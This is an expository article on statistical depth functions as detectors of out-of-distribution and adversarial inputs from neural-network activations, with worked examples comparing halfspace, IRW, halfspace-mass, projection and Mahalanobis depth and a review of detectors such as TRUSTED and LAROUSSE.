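# Statistical depth as a monitor for unusual inputs and activations in deployed models

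## What is statistical depth, and how would it flag unusual inputs?

Statistical depth measures how central a point is within a distribution. A depth function gives the point a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is high in the middle of the distribution and low towards its edges. It doesn't require assuming that the distribution has a particular shape, such as a bell curve. Statisticians have used depth since the 1970s to find typical values and outliers in data with several variables. Since 2022, a small body of work has applied it to the inner workings of neural networks to flag inputs unlike those a model normally handles.

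### Activations, detectors and how to grade them

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. For each input, a layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. An activation with 500 numbers is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the activations of many inputs form a cloud of points. A depth monitor stores a cloud of activations from normal inputs, usually taken from the training data, as its reference set. It then scores each new activation by where it lies relative to that cloud.

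Such a monitor might catch two kinds of unusual input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, as when a model that classifies film reviews as good or bad receives a tax form. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the model err, often by a change so small that a person would overlook it. A plain classifier has no option to reject either kind, so it labels even the tax form "good" or "bad".

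Depth-based detectors share a procedure with three steps:

1. Run the input through the model and extract its activations from one or more layers.
2. Score the activations against the reference set with a depth function.
3. Compare the score with a threshold, and raise an alarm if the score is at or below it.

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) introduced TRUSTED, a detector of unusual inputs to text classifiers. TRUSTED averages a text's activations over all layers, computes the depth of this average among the averages of the training texts that the classifier put in the same class, and flags the text if the depth is at or below the threshold. The method requires no retraining of the classifier, no examples of anomalies, and no assumptions about what anomalies will look like or how often they will occur. This suits deployment,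 where operators seldom know either.

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its scores on inputs known to be normal with its scores on inputs known to be anomalous. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random normal input gets a more normal score than a random anomalous one. Perfect separation gives 100%, guessing gives 50%, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0%. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies.

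The two figures can give different impressions. Suppose three normal inputs score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and two anomalous ones score 0.20 and 0.05. The normal input has the higher score in five of the six possible normal-anomalous pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. But catching both anomalies requires flagging every score of 0.20 or below, which includes the normal input at 0.10 and gives a false-alarm rate of one in three.

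### Tukey's depth

In *Mathematics and the Picturing of Data*, John Tukey (1975) began with numbers on a line. He sorted them and found the depth of each by "counting in from the nearest end". Among seven values, the smallest and largest have depth 1, their neighbours have depth 2, and the median, which is fourth from either end, has depth 4. Depth on a line is a kind of rank that treats the low and high ends alike.

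Data with two or more variables have no natural order from smallest to largest. Neither (3, 1) nor (1, 3) is clearly the larger, so there are no ranks and no obvious median. *Statistical depth in abstract metric spaces* (Geenens, Nieto-Reyes and Francisci, 2021) therefore describes depth as a surrogate for the missing ranks. *Multivariate Analysis by Data Depth* (Liu, Parelius and Singh, 1999) orders the data from the centre outward instead. It also points out that methods that rank each variable separately often run into difficulty when the variables depend on one another. For example, if the data form a long thin cloud along the diagonal from (−3, −3) to (3, 3), the point (2, −2) has an unremarkable value in each coordinate but lies far outside the cloud.

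Tukey's solution was to cut the plane with lines. A line with a direction divides points in the plane into a left part and a right part, just as a value on the number line divides the data there. Tukey noted that each direction has exactly one line with *i* points on it or to its left and *i* − 1 points strictly to its left. This is a line of depth *i*, and the lines of depth *i* for all directions together form a closed loop.

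Later statisticians usually state the idea as a formula for single points. A halfspace is one side of a flat cut through space (a line in the plane, a plane in three dimensions, and so on), and a closed halfspace includes the cut. Halfspace depth, also known as Tukey's depth, is the smallest share of the distribution in any closed halfspace containing the point. In the notation of Zuo and Serfling (2000), in *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function*, the depth of a point x in a distribution P is

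HD(x, P) = inf { P(H) : H is a closed halfspace and x ∈ H },

where "inf" (infimum) stands for the smallest value, or the limit of ever smaller ones. For a reference set of n points x₁, …, xₙ this becomes a matter of counting:

HD(x) = the minimum, over all directions u, of (1/n) × (the number of points xᵢ with ⟨u, xᵢ − x⟩ ≥ 0).

The inner product ⟨u, xᵢ − x⟩ is positive when xᵢ lies further along the direction u than x does. For each direction, we count the share of the data level with x or ahead of it, and the depth of x is the smallest such share. On a line there are only two directions, so depth is the smaller of the two tails. *Eikonal depth* (Molina-Fructuoso and Murray, 2022) shows how the general formula extends this case. In hundreds of dimensions, searching over directions takes a lot of computation, and other depth functions avoid this search.

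Five points are enough to try the formula by hand: the centre of a square, (0, 0), and its four corners, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

- The centre has depth 3/5. Any line through it leaves at least two corners on each side or on the line, and the centre itself counts too.
- A corner has depth 1/5. A line can touch the square at that corner alone, with all other points behind it.
- The point (0.5, 0) also has depth 1/5. A vertical cut there leaves two corners to its right, but a tilted one does better: the halfspace x + y ≥ 0.5 contains (0.5, 0) and, of the five data points, only (1, 1).
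- The point (2, 0) has depth 0, because a vertical line through it leaves the whole data set on the left.

The same tilted cut works for every other place inside the square. Depth is therefore 3/5 at a single spot, 1/5 over the rest of the square, and 0 everywhere outside. *Half-space mass* (Chen, Ting and colleagues, 2015) describes this layered pattern as typical of halfspace depth on a finite set of points, and *Distributionally Robust Halfspace Depth* (Ivanovs and Mozharovskyi, 2021) describes its staircase form. In a monitor, this pattern produces tied scores. An activation just outside the convex hull of the reference set (the smallest convex shape that contains all its points) scores 0, and so does one a thousand times further away.

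A finite reference set also pulls the scores down. Ivanovs and Mozharovskyi trace this to the minimum in the formula. For any fixed direction, the share in the sample equals the true share on average. But the formula uses the direction with the fewest points in the sample, so the average of the minimum cannot exceed the true depth and is commonly below it. According to *Data depth and floating body* (2018), the sample depth approaches the true depth for any distribution as the sample grows. In Ivanovs and Mozharovskyi's simulations with normal, skewed normal and exponential data, the gap shrinks as the sample grows from 10 points to 1,280, but those simulations had two dimensions, and an activation may have hundreds.

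### Four properties of a depth function

By the end of the 1990s statisticians had proposed many depth functions, each defining centrality differently. Zuo and Serfling objected that these functions were being introduced ad hoc, with no common standard for choosing between them. They defined a statistical depth function by four properties that Regina Liu had studied in 1990 for one particular depth. In what follows, D(x, F) denotes the depth of x in a distribution F with centre or deepest point θ.

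- Affine invariance: rescaling, rotating, shearing or shifting the space leaves the score unchanged, provided that the data and the point undergo the same transformation. In symbols, the depth of Ax + b in the transformed distribution equals D(x, F), for every invertible matrix A and every vector b.
- Maximality at the centre: if the distribution is symmetric about a unique point θ, no point is deeper than θ.
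- Decrease along rays: as a point moves away from the deepest point in a straight line, its depth never rises. In symbols, D(x, F) ≤ D(θ + α(x − θ), F) for every α between 0 and 1.
- Vanishing at infinity: the depth of x approaches 0 as x moves infinitely far away.

Halfspace depth has all four properties. It is affine invariant because an invertible affine map turns halfspaces into halfspaces that hold the same share of the data. For the centre, Zuo and Serfling use a broad notion of symmetry: θ is a centre if every closed halfspace that contains it holds at least half of the distribution. Then θ has depth at least 1/2, and it is the deepest point because any deeper point would be a second centre, while θ is assumed to be the only one. Depth never increases along a ray from θ because any halfspace that contains the nearer of two points but not θ can be cut parallel to its boundary to give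 a smaller halfspace that contains the farther point, and the smaller halfspace cannot hold more data. Finally, depth approaches zero far from the data because a very distant point lies in a halfspace that faces away from the data and holds almost none of it.

Three of these properties directly affect how a monitor behaves. Affine invariance means that scores don't depend on the scale of each coordinate, so one coordinate of an activation can run from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000. Vanishing at infinity gives extreme activations low scores. Decrease along rays means that an activation's score never rises as it moves straight out from the centre. Not every function called a depth has all these properties. For example, Geenens and colleagues found symmetric distributions for which lens depth, a score that depends only on distances between points, neither peaks at the centre nor decreases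 steadily away from it.

*Central subspace data depth* (2026) still defines depth by properties taken from Liu and from Zuo and Serfling. But *A Study of Functional Depths* (2015) records criticism of the definition, particularly of maximality at the centre. Keith Baggerly and David Scott objected to this property in 1999, with multi-peaked data in mind.

### Central is not the same as common

Their objection matters a great deal for anomaly detection, as a ring-shaped distribution shows. Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with none inside. Every line through the center cuts the circle in half, so the center has halfspace depth 1/2, the highest value for this distribution. Molina-Fructuoso and Murray note that 1/2 is the maximum for spherical distributions in any number of dimensions. Yet the density at the center is zero. A point at distance r from the center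 has depth arccos(r)/π, which is 1/3 halfway out and 0 on the circle itself, where all the data are.

Suppose that the normal activations of some layer formed such a ring and that anomalous inputs landed in the hole. Every anomaly would get a higher depth than every normal input, and the AUROC would be 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A density-based detector, which measures how many normal inputs lie near the new one, would easily detect these anomalies. Real activations need not form rings, but the same problem can arise when data on a line form two separate groups. *Theoretical properties of angular halfspace depth* (2024) gives an example in which half the data lie between −2 and −1 and half between 1 and 2. The deepest points make up the whole interval from −1 to 1, including the empty gap. If a small fraction of the data moves from one group to the other, the deepest point moves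 from the gap into the larger group.

Zuo and Serfling knew of the problem and thought the user has to choose. A depth function that is greatest at a single centre should tend to ignore separate peaks. One that responds to each peak can give low depth to points between the peaks, but it is worse at ordering points from the centre outward. Zuo and Serfling chose the single centre. Liu, Parelius and Singh list a "likelihood depth" that follows every peak, but it is by definition the probability density, and Zuo and Serfling thought it better to call it that.

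Whether depth or density is the better choice for a monitor depends on the shape of the normal activations. If they form one rounded cloud, most of them lie near its middle, so depth and density largely agree. If they form several groups, halfspace depth over the whole set will not flag an input that falls between the groups. TRUSTED compares each input with its predicted class, which removes the gaps between classes, but a single class may still contain several groups.

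### Mahalanobis distance as a depth

Before depth came into use in this field, a standard way to score an activation was its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set. This is the distance from the mean, measured in units set by the covariance of the reference set, so that a step in a direction where the data vary widely counts for less than an equal step in a direction where they hardly vary. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

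d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The formula 1/(1 + d²(x)) turns the Mahalanobis distance d(x) into a depth that is 1 at the mean and approaches 0 far away. Zuo and Serfling prove that this Mahalanobis depth has all four properties for symmetric distributions, as long as the estimated centre matches the point of symmetry and the estimates of centre and covariance transform correctly when the coordinates change.

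In the example of the square and its centre, the mean is (0, 0), and the sample covariance (with division by n − 1 = 4) is the identity matrix. Mahalanobis distance is then ordinary distance, and the two depths compare as follows:

| Point | Halfspace depth | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3/5 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1/5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1) | 1/5 | 2 | 0.33 |
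| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.20 |

Both depths give the same order, except that halfspace depth has a tie where Mahalanobis depth does not. The difference grows further out. The point (20, 0) has a Mahalanobis depth of about 0.002, a hundredth of the value at (2, 0), while halfspace depth is 0 at both points.

Converting Mahalanobis distance to Mahalanobis depth only reverses the order of the values, so a detector has the same AUROC and false-alarm rate with either. For normally distributed data, halfspace depth, Mahalanobis distance and density also rank the inputs identically. After standardisation, the data have the same bell curve in every direction, so the smallest tail at x lies straight outward from the mean. Its share of the data is Φ(−d(x)), which falls as d(x) grows, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Mahalanobis distance has the same problem with the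 ring as halfspace depth, because the mean of a ring is in its empty middle.

The scores differ when the data are skewed. Liu and colleagues drew contours of equal depth for a sample from a two-dimensional exponential distribution, where points cluster in the lower left and thin out up and to the right. The Mahalanobis contours spread almost evenly around the mean. Simplicial depth, the chance that a point lies in a triangle of three random data points, gave contours that fanned out toward the long tail, and the halfspace depth contours were similar. On such data, a Mahalanobis detector would flag too many inputs along the tail and too few on the short side.

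Mahalanobis and halfspace depth also differ in how well they tolerate bad data in the reference set. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move it arbitrarily far. A single extreme value can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. For the deepest point under halfspace depth, Zuo and Serfling give a breakdown point of 1/3 on typical data sets. Mahalanobis depth is vulnerable because it uses the mean and ordinary covariance, not because of its formula, and they expected that more robust estimates of both would give it a high breakdown point too.

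## How can depth be computed in hundreds of dimensions?

The examples so far had one or two dimensions, where a point's depth can be worked out with pencil and paper. Activations have far more. BERT, one of the text encoders on which Colombo and colleagues tested TRUSTED, produces 768 numbers per layer in its standard size. In a space that large, nobody can compute halfspace depth exactly, random search approximates it badly, and even an exact computation would give almost every input a score of 0. Depth monitors therefore use other depth functions, mostly ones that average over random directions instead of searching for the worst one.

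### Why halfspace depth fails on activations

Mozharovskyi and Valla (2022), in *Anomaly detection using data depth*, report that the most efficient implemented algorithm for halfspace depth takes on the order of n^(d−1) log n steps for n reference points in d dimensions. With 1,000 points, that is about ten million steps in three dimensions and about 10²⁸ in ten, which would take some 300 billion years at a billion steps a second. A much better algorithm is unlikely, because computing the halfspace depth of a single point in arbitrary dimension is NP-hard. A fast method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

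Tukey depth can be approximated by checking a random sample of directions instead of all of them. For each sampled direction, one finds the share of reference points level with or beyond the new point, then takes the smallest share as the estimate. This estimate is never below the true depth, but it is too high whenever the sample misses the directions where the share is smallest. *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* (2023) credits the idea to Dyckerhoff and, independently, to Cuesta-Albertos and Nieto-Reyes, and notes that the method is useful only if a reasonably small number of directions is enough.

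Nagy, Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi (2019), in *Uniform convergence rates for the approximated halfspace and projection depth*, worked out how much too high it can be. For a standard normal distribution, where depth never exceeds 0.5, their bounds on the error at the worst-placed point are as follows:

| Random directions | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
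| 100 | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.270 | 0.409 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.040 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.143 |
| 100,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.100 |

The errors in their simulations matched these bounds closely. They conclude that above five dimensions, hundreds of thousands of random directions may not be enough.

Random directions approximate the depth well only if one of them falls close to the best direction. The share of directions within a small angle of a given one shrinks like that angle to the power d − 1. With n random directions, the largest gap between any direction and its nearest random neighbour therefore shrinks only at a rate of order (log n / n)^(1/(d−1)). If the tail share changes smoothly with direction, the error in the depth shrinks at this rate too, or at its square for bell-shaped clouds. For d = 768, the expression equals 0.994 with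 a thousand directions and 0.986 with a million. Colombo and colleagues quote the same rate with n as the number of reference points, but Nagy and colleagues define n as the number of directions, so collecting more data would not reduce this error.

With a finite reference set, some points just outside a flat face of the convex hull will get a positive score however many directions one draws. Their true depth is 0, but only directions almost exactly perpendicular to the face reveal this.

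Even if halfspace depth is computed exactly, it can be 0 for a typical activation. Suppose ordinary activations follow a standard normal distribution, so that each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of an activation from the mean is then a sum of d terms that average 1 each, so a typical activation lies about √d from the mean, or 27.7 for d = 768. By the formula from the previous section, its depth is Φ(−|x|), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹. Among a million reference activations, the expected number lying beyond it in the outward direction is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶³. In practice there are none, so its depth in that sample is exactly 0.

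An anomalous activation further out also scores 0, so every pair of normal and anomalous inputs is tied. If a tie counts as half a success, the AUROC is 50%. Any threshold that catches one anomaly also flags every normal input. Stretching the cloud of activations doesn't change the depths, because halfspace depth is affine invariant. Reducing the dimension helps only if the reduction is large. A typical point has a depth of about 8 × 10⁻¹³ in 50 dimensions and 0.0008 in ten.

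Searching random directions would hide these zeros but not solve the problem. For a typical point in this cloud, the share of the data beyond it in a random direction is about equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The smallest of 1,000 such shares averages about 0.001. This minimum has little to do with the true depth, and it varies from one set of random directions to another by about as much as its average value.

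Chen and colleagues approximated halfspace depth with 5,000 random halfspaces and used it to find anomalies in three real data sets with 617, 649 and 4,702 dimensions. The AUROC was 68%, 56% and 53%, respectively. They found that as the number of dimensions grows, more points sit at the outer fringe of the convex hull, where they all have the same minimum halfspace depth.

### IRW depth: averaging the tails

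Integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth keeps the tail shares but averages them over all directions instead of taking the smallest. Ramsay, Durocher and Leblanc (2019) studied it as the integral of one-dimensional Tukey depth. In symbols,

IRW(x, P) = the average, over all directions u, of min { P(⟨u, X⟩ ≤ ⟨u, x⟩), P(⟨u, X⟩ ≥ ⟨u, x⟩) },

where X is a random point from the distribution P. A computer estimates this average by sampling:

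1. Draw d independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a direction that is uniformly random over the sphere.
2. Project the new activation and all reference activations onto the direction by taking inner products.
3. Find the share of reference activations at or below the new one and the share at or above it, and keep the smaller.
4. Repeat for K directions and average the results.

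The five-point data set from the previous section, a square with its centre, shows the difference. The point (2, 0) lies outside the square. As the direction turns through 180 degrees, no data points lie beyond (2, 0) for 90 of those degrees, one does for 53 and two do for 37. The average is 0.705 points out of five, or a depth of 0.14.

| Point | Halfspace depth | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
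| (0.5, 0) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.14 |
| (20, 0) | 0 | 0.013 |

*Affine invariant integrated rank-weighted statistical depth* (Clémençon, Mozharovskyi and Staerman, 2023) lists two advantages over halfspace depth. Points outside the data get different scores instead of tying, and no single noisy direction can determine the score.

The amount of computation is proportional to K × n × d. With K = 1,000 directions, n = 10,000 reference activations and d = 768 dimensions, scoring one input from scratch takes 7.7 billion multiplications. But an operator can project and sort the reference set once and store the resulting ten million numbers. Each new input then needs 768,000 multiplications for its own projections, plus a search of about 14 comparisons in each of the 1,000 sorted lists.

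### What IRW depth measures in a high-dimensional cloud

For the standard normal distribution, a short calculation shows what the average amounts to. Along any direction u the data follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, so the smaller tail at x is Φ(−|⟨u, x⟩|). When d is large, each coordinate of a random direction is close to normal with variance 1/d. The projection ⟨u, x⟩ therefore behaves like rZ, where Z is a standard normal number and r = |x|/√d is the distance of x relative to that of a typical point. This gives

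IRW(x) ≈ E[Φ(−r|Z|)] = P(Y > r|Z|),

where Y is another standard normal number, independent of Z. The point (Z, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin of the plane. The condition Y > r|Z| selects a wedge with an angle of π − 2 arctan(r), out of a full circle of 2π. Hence

IRW(x) ≈ 1/2 − arctan(r)/π.

The depth is 0.5 at the mean, 0.25 at a typical point's distance from it, 0.15 at twice that distance and 0.03 at ten times. It falls steadily with distance from the mean, so it ranks points in the same order as Mahalanobis distance.

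The scores of normal inputs lie close together. In 768 dimensions, the distance of a normal activation from the mean averages 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. By the formula, the depth then has a standard deviation of about 0.004.

Sampling the directions adds an error of similar size. For a typical point, the smaller tail is roughly uniform between 0 and 0.5 across directions, with a standard deviation of 0.144. Averaging over K directions divides this by √K, leaving an error of about 0.0046 with 1,000 directions and 0.0014 with 10,000. Using the same directions for every input does not cancel the error, because each input projects onto them differently. The spread of the K values gives an estimate of this error, so each score can have a confidence interval without sampling more directions, as Clémençon and colleagues point out.

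For an anomaly at twice the typical distance none of this matters: its depth is lower by 0.10, many times the combined spread. Fainter anomalies need more directions. Suppose the anomalous activations lie only 5% further out than normal ones, because every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1. The formula and the two spreads then give these results:

| Random directions | AUROC |
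|---|---|
| 100 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| No sampling error | 91% |

Ten thousand directions therefore give nearly all the benefit of the score in this case, but no practical number would be enough for halfspace depth.

The formula also shows that the monitor can miss activations that are unusually close to the mean. Practically no normal activation lies at half the typical distance from the mean, but one that did would have an IRW depth of 0.35, well above the typical 0.25, so the monitor would not flag it. The ring had the same problem, and a Gaussian cloud in hundreds of dimensions is also a thin shell around an empty middle. Using density instead would not help here, because the Gaussian density is highest at the mean even though almost no points fall near it.

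### Halfspace-mass depth: random cuts made in advance

IRW depth cuts the reference set at the new point in every direction. Chen and colleagues make their cuts before any new point arrives. In their halfspace-mass depth, the preparation consists of the following steps, which the algorithm repeats t times:

1. Draw a random direction.
2. Draw a small subsample of ψ reference points, without replacement.
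3. Project the subsample onto the direction and note the smallest and largest values.
4. Pick a random split point in an interval centred midway between these two values. The interval is λ times as long as the distance between them.
5. Store the direction, the split point, and the shares of the subsample below the split and at or above it.

To score a new point, the algorithm projects it onto each stored direction, checks which side of the split it falls on, and looks up the share stored for that side. The depth is the average of the t shares. Suppose that in one direction, a subsample of ten points has projections between 2 and 8, the split falls at 3.5, and two of the points lie below it. A new point that projects to 7 gets a share of 0.8 for that direction, and one that projects to 1 gets 0.2.

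After this preparation, the monitor no longer needs the reference set. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, use the method in LAROUSSE, a detector of adversarial texts, with 10,000 directions (t) and subsamples of 32 (ψ). For 768 dimensions (d), preparation takes on the order of t × ψ × d steps, or about 250 million. Scoring an input takes on the order of t × d steps, or about 7.7 million, regardless of the size of the reference set.

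LAROUSSE sets λ to 0.5, although Chen and colleagues say that λ should be at least 1. The range of 32 normally distributed numbers averages about four standard deviations, so with λ = 0.5 nearly all splits fall within about one standard deviation of the centre. Along any one direction, the score therefore hardly distinguishes a point two standard deviations out from one twenty out. This matters less over thousands of directions, because an activation further from the mean falls outside the splits in more of them.

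Halfspace-mass depth also doesn't approach 0 far from the data. A very distant point lies beyond the split in nearly every direction, so its depth is about the average share of the data on the outer side of a random split. For a symmetric cloud, that average is 1/2. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, with λ = 1 and no subsampling, the depth is 0.75 in the middle and 0.5 at both ends and everywhere beyond them. A detector uses only the order of the scores, so a floor of 1/2 is harmless in itself.

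On skewed data, however, the minimum depth differs between the two sides. For exponential data with a mean of 1, cut off at 7, Chen and colleagues' one-dimensional formula gives every point above 7 a depth of 0.14 and every point below 0 a depth of 0.86. A point below 0, however far away, is therefore rated deeper than about a fifth of the data. Random projections that mix hundreds of coordinates tend to be less skewed than this, so the problem should be milder for activations.

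In experiments by Chen and colleagues, averaging raised the AUROC on the three high-dimensional data sets from 68%, 56% and 53% with halfspace depth to 82%, 92% and 78% with halfspace-mass depth. A much simpler depth, based only on the average distance from a point to the reference points, did equally well, with 84%, 92% and 79%. The gain therefore comes from avoiding ties, not from anything specific to halfspaces. In low dimensions, halfspace depth was sometimes better. On a three-dimensional data set of network traffic, it reached 83% against 77%, because the anomalies lay in a corner of the data, where halfspace depth gives its lowest score.

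### Projection depth and the worst direction

An average can dilute a strong signal that appears in only a few directions. Projection depth takes the opposite approach and scores a point by the direction in which it looks most extreme:

PD(x) = 1 / (1 + O(x)), where O(x) = the maximum, over all directions u, of |⟨u, x⟩ − med| / MAD.

Here "med" is the median of the reference projections in direction u, and MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median of their distances from that median. Halfspace depth also uses the worst direction, but only counts the points beyond x. Projection depth measures how far out x lies, so it stays positive outside the hull and keeps falling as x moves farther away. It is also affine invariant. Mozharovskyi and Valla note that the coordinates of the worst direction indicate which variables made the point anomalous.

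But computing projection depth still requires finding the worst direction. In the standard normal cloud, that direction points from the mean to x, and the MAD is 0.674 in every direction. A typical point in 768 dimensions is about 27.7 from the mean, so O(x) = 27.7/0.674 = 41 and its projection depth is 0.024. With 1,000 random directions, the point's largest projection is only about 3.4 in absolute value, which gives a depth of about 0.17. These 1,000 directions are enough to estimate the IRW average to within 0.005, but they underestimate the maximum by a factor of eight.

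To test how much a better search helps, Mozharovskyi and Valla simulated 1,000 points, 5% of them anomalies in a tight cluster displaced along the direction in which the normal data vary least. In ten dimensions, one search repeatedly narrowed its random draws around the best direction it had found. Using only 200 directions, it detected all the anomalies without false alarms and scored the whole data set in under 20 seconds on one processor core. In 50 dimensions, purely random search failed. The Nelder–Mead method, a step-by-step optimiser, began to give useful results, though the task remained hard.

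Even a search that finds the exact worst direction can leave a large shift in one coordinate hard to detect. In the standard normal cloud, O(x) is proportional to distance from the mean, so projection depth ranks points exactly as IRW depth does. Suppose an otherwise normal activation has one of its 768 coordinates shifted by ten standard deviations. The shift would be obvious from that coordinate alone, but it increases the activation's distance from the mean only from about 27.7 to 29.5 and lowers its IRW depth only from 0.25 to 0.24. The worst direction does not isolate the shift, because it also picks up the ordinary variation in the other 767 coordinates.

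Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, addresses this weakness with WAND, a detector for tabular data that measures how far each point sticks out along random directions and gives more weight to directions that contain extreme points. Diop found that random directions alone systematically miss anomalies confined to a single variable, so WAND also checks every coordinate axis. He proves a bound on the number of random directions needed to expose every anomaly, but says the bound is most useful in low to moderate dimensions.

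### The price of losing affine invariance

Shifting the data, rotating them or multiplying all coordinates by the same number doesn't change IRW depth, but rescaling one coordinate on its own does. Clémençon and colleagues give a small example with three data points, (−1, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 1), where the points (0, 1) and (3, 2) both have an IRW depth of 0.25. Doubling the second coordinate of every point, which is only a change of units, breaks the tie and gives depths of about 0.22 and 0.28. (The paper gives 5/24 and 7/24, apparently because it halves an angle where it should halve the tangent, but the order is the same.)

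The effect is much larger when the scales differ more. Suppose normal data have two independent, normally distributed coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The points (50, 0) and (0, 5) both lie five standard deviations from the mean along one axis, so they have the same Mahalanobis distance. Numerical integration over all directions gives these IRW depths:

| Point | Mahalanobis distance | IRW depth | IRW depth after rescaling both coordinates to standard deviation 1 |
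|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 5 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| (6.5, 0) | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

By IRW depth, the point (0, 5), a clear anomaly, is no more unusual than (6.5, 0), which is well inside the data. Nearly every random direction has a component along the long axis, and the spread along that axis dominates the projected data. At 45 degrees, for example, the projected data have a standard deviation of 7.1, while (0, 5) projects to only 3.5.

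The same reasoning carries over to high dimensions. If no small group of directions holds most of the variance, the projected data have nearly the same variance in every random direction, namely T/d, where T is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

IRW(x) ≈ 1/2 − arctan(|x|/√T)/π,

with |x| measured from the mean. This is a function of ordinary, unscaled distance. IRW depth matched Mahalanobis distance in the standard normal cloud only because all coordinates had the same variance.

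For example, suppose half of the 768 coordinates have a standard deviation of 10 and the other half have a standard deviation of 1, and anomalous inputs double the standard deviation of the low-variance coordinates. By this formula, IRW depth would separate them from normal inputs with an AUROC of about 62%, even with unlimited directions. Mahalanobis distance with the correct covariance would separate them almost perfectly. If the anomalies affected the high-variance coordinates instead, both scores would detect them. How much worse IRW depth performs than Mahalanobis distance therefore depends on whether anomalies appear in the parts of an activation that normally vary little.

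### Restoring affine invariance

Clémençon and colleagues fix the defect by whitening the data before computing IRW depth. Whitening multiplies every point by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix, so that the transformed coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Several matrices satisfy this condition, but they differ only by rotations and reflections, which don't change IRW depth. Clémençon and colleagues call the result affine-invariant IRW depth. It has all four properties that Zuo and Serfling required, and they report that it detects anomalies better than plain IRW depth. In the example with standard deviations 10 and 1, it gives (50, 0) and (0, 5) the same depth (last column of the table).

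Projecting the whitened point Wx onto a direction u gives the same number as projecting x onto Wᵀu, and the length of Wᵀu does not affect tail shares. The affine-invariant version is therefore IRW depth with the directions tilted towards those in which the data vary little. In the two-coordinate example, a direction at 45 degrees tilts to about 84 degrees, almost parallel to the short axis.

The repair uses the covariance matrix, which Colombo and colleagues had chosen IRW depth to avoid. They note that inverting the matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, that a detector treating each class separately has to store one matrix per class, and that the inverse can be unreliable when data are scarce. For d = 768, the inversion takes roughly 450 million operations, which is modest and only has to be done once. Scarce data is a more serious problem, because the sample covariance matrix has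 no inverse when a class has 768 or fewer reference activations. In that case, Clémençon and colleagues advise reducing the number of dimensions first.

Having slightly more data than dimensions isn't enough either. An estimated covariance matrix fits the reference set better than it fits new data, and inverting the matrix magnifies the mismatch. If activations are normally distributed, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input from the same distribution is about d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2), instead of d. With 1,000 reference activations in 768 dimensions, such inputs appear 2.1 times as far from the mean as they should. Their affine-invariant IRW depth is about 0.14, roughly what an anomaly at twice the typical distance would score if the covariance were known exactly. With 10,000 reference activations, they appear 1.04 times as far away as they should, and their depth is 0.244, close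 to the correct 0.25.

A robust covariance estimate would protect the score from bad data in the reference set, but it is hard to compute exactly. Mozharovskyi and Valla compared more than a dozen depth functions and found none that was affine invariant, robust, and exactly computable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Whitening with a robust covariance matrix would solve this, but they note that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a matrix exactly without further assumptions about the data.

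## How well does depth detect out-of-distribution text?

In 2022, Colombo and colleagues introduced a detector called TRUSTED and ran the first large test of depth on the activations of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. On average, TRUSTED detected OOD text better than the best version of Mahalanobis distance in the comparison, with an AUROC of 97.0% against 93.8% and a false-alarm rate of 15.4% against 19.8%. But this advantage depended on averaging activations over layers, and a later test on a wider range of datasets put depth well behind.

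### How the 2022 experiment worked

Colombo and colleagues built text classifiers from three pretrained encoders: BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with an improved training procedure. They fine-tuned each encoder on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 2 | 67,349 |
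| IMDB | Sentiment of whole film reviews | 2 | 22,500 |
| TREC | Type of question | 6 | 4,907 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topic of online posts | 20 | 15,056 |

The classifiers correctly labelled between 91% and 97% of test texts. For each classifier, texts from its own dataset counted as normal and texts from the other three as OOD. Four further datasets served only as OOD text. RTE and MNLI contain pairs of sentences for testing logical inference, Multi30K provided image captions, and WMT16, a translation dataset, provided its English half. For a classifier that sorts questions by type, for example, film reviews and captions were OOD. Most of these differences would be obvious to a human reader. IMDB and SST-2 were the closest pair, since both consist of film reviews.

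Earlier studies had mostly compared detectors on a single trained model. Colombo and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from 1,000 to 20,000 steps. They report five checkpoints but list six. Their main results are averages over 1,440 combinations of encoder, seed, checkpoint and datasets.

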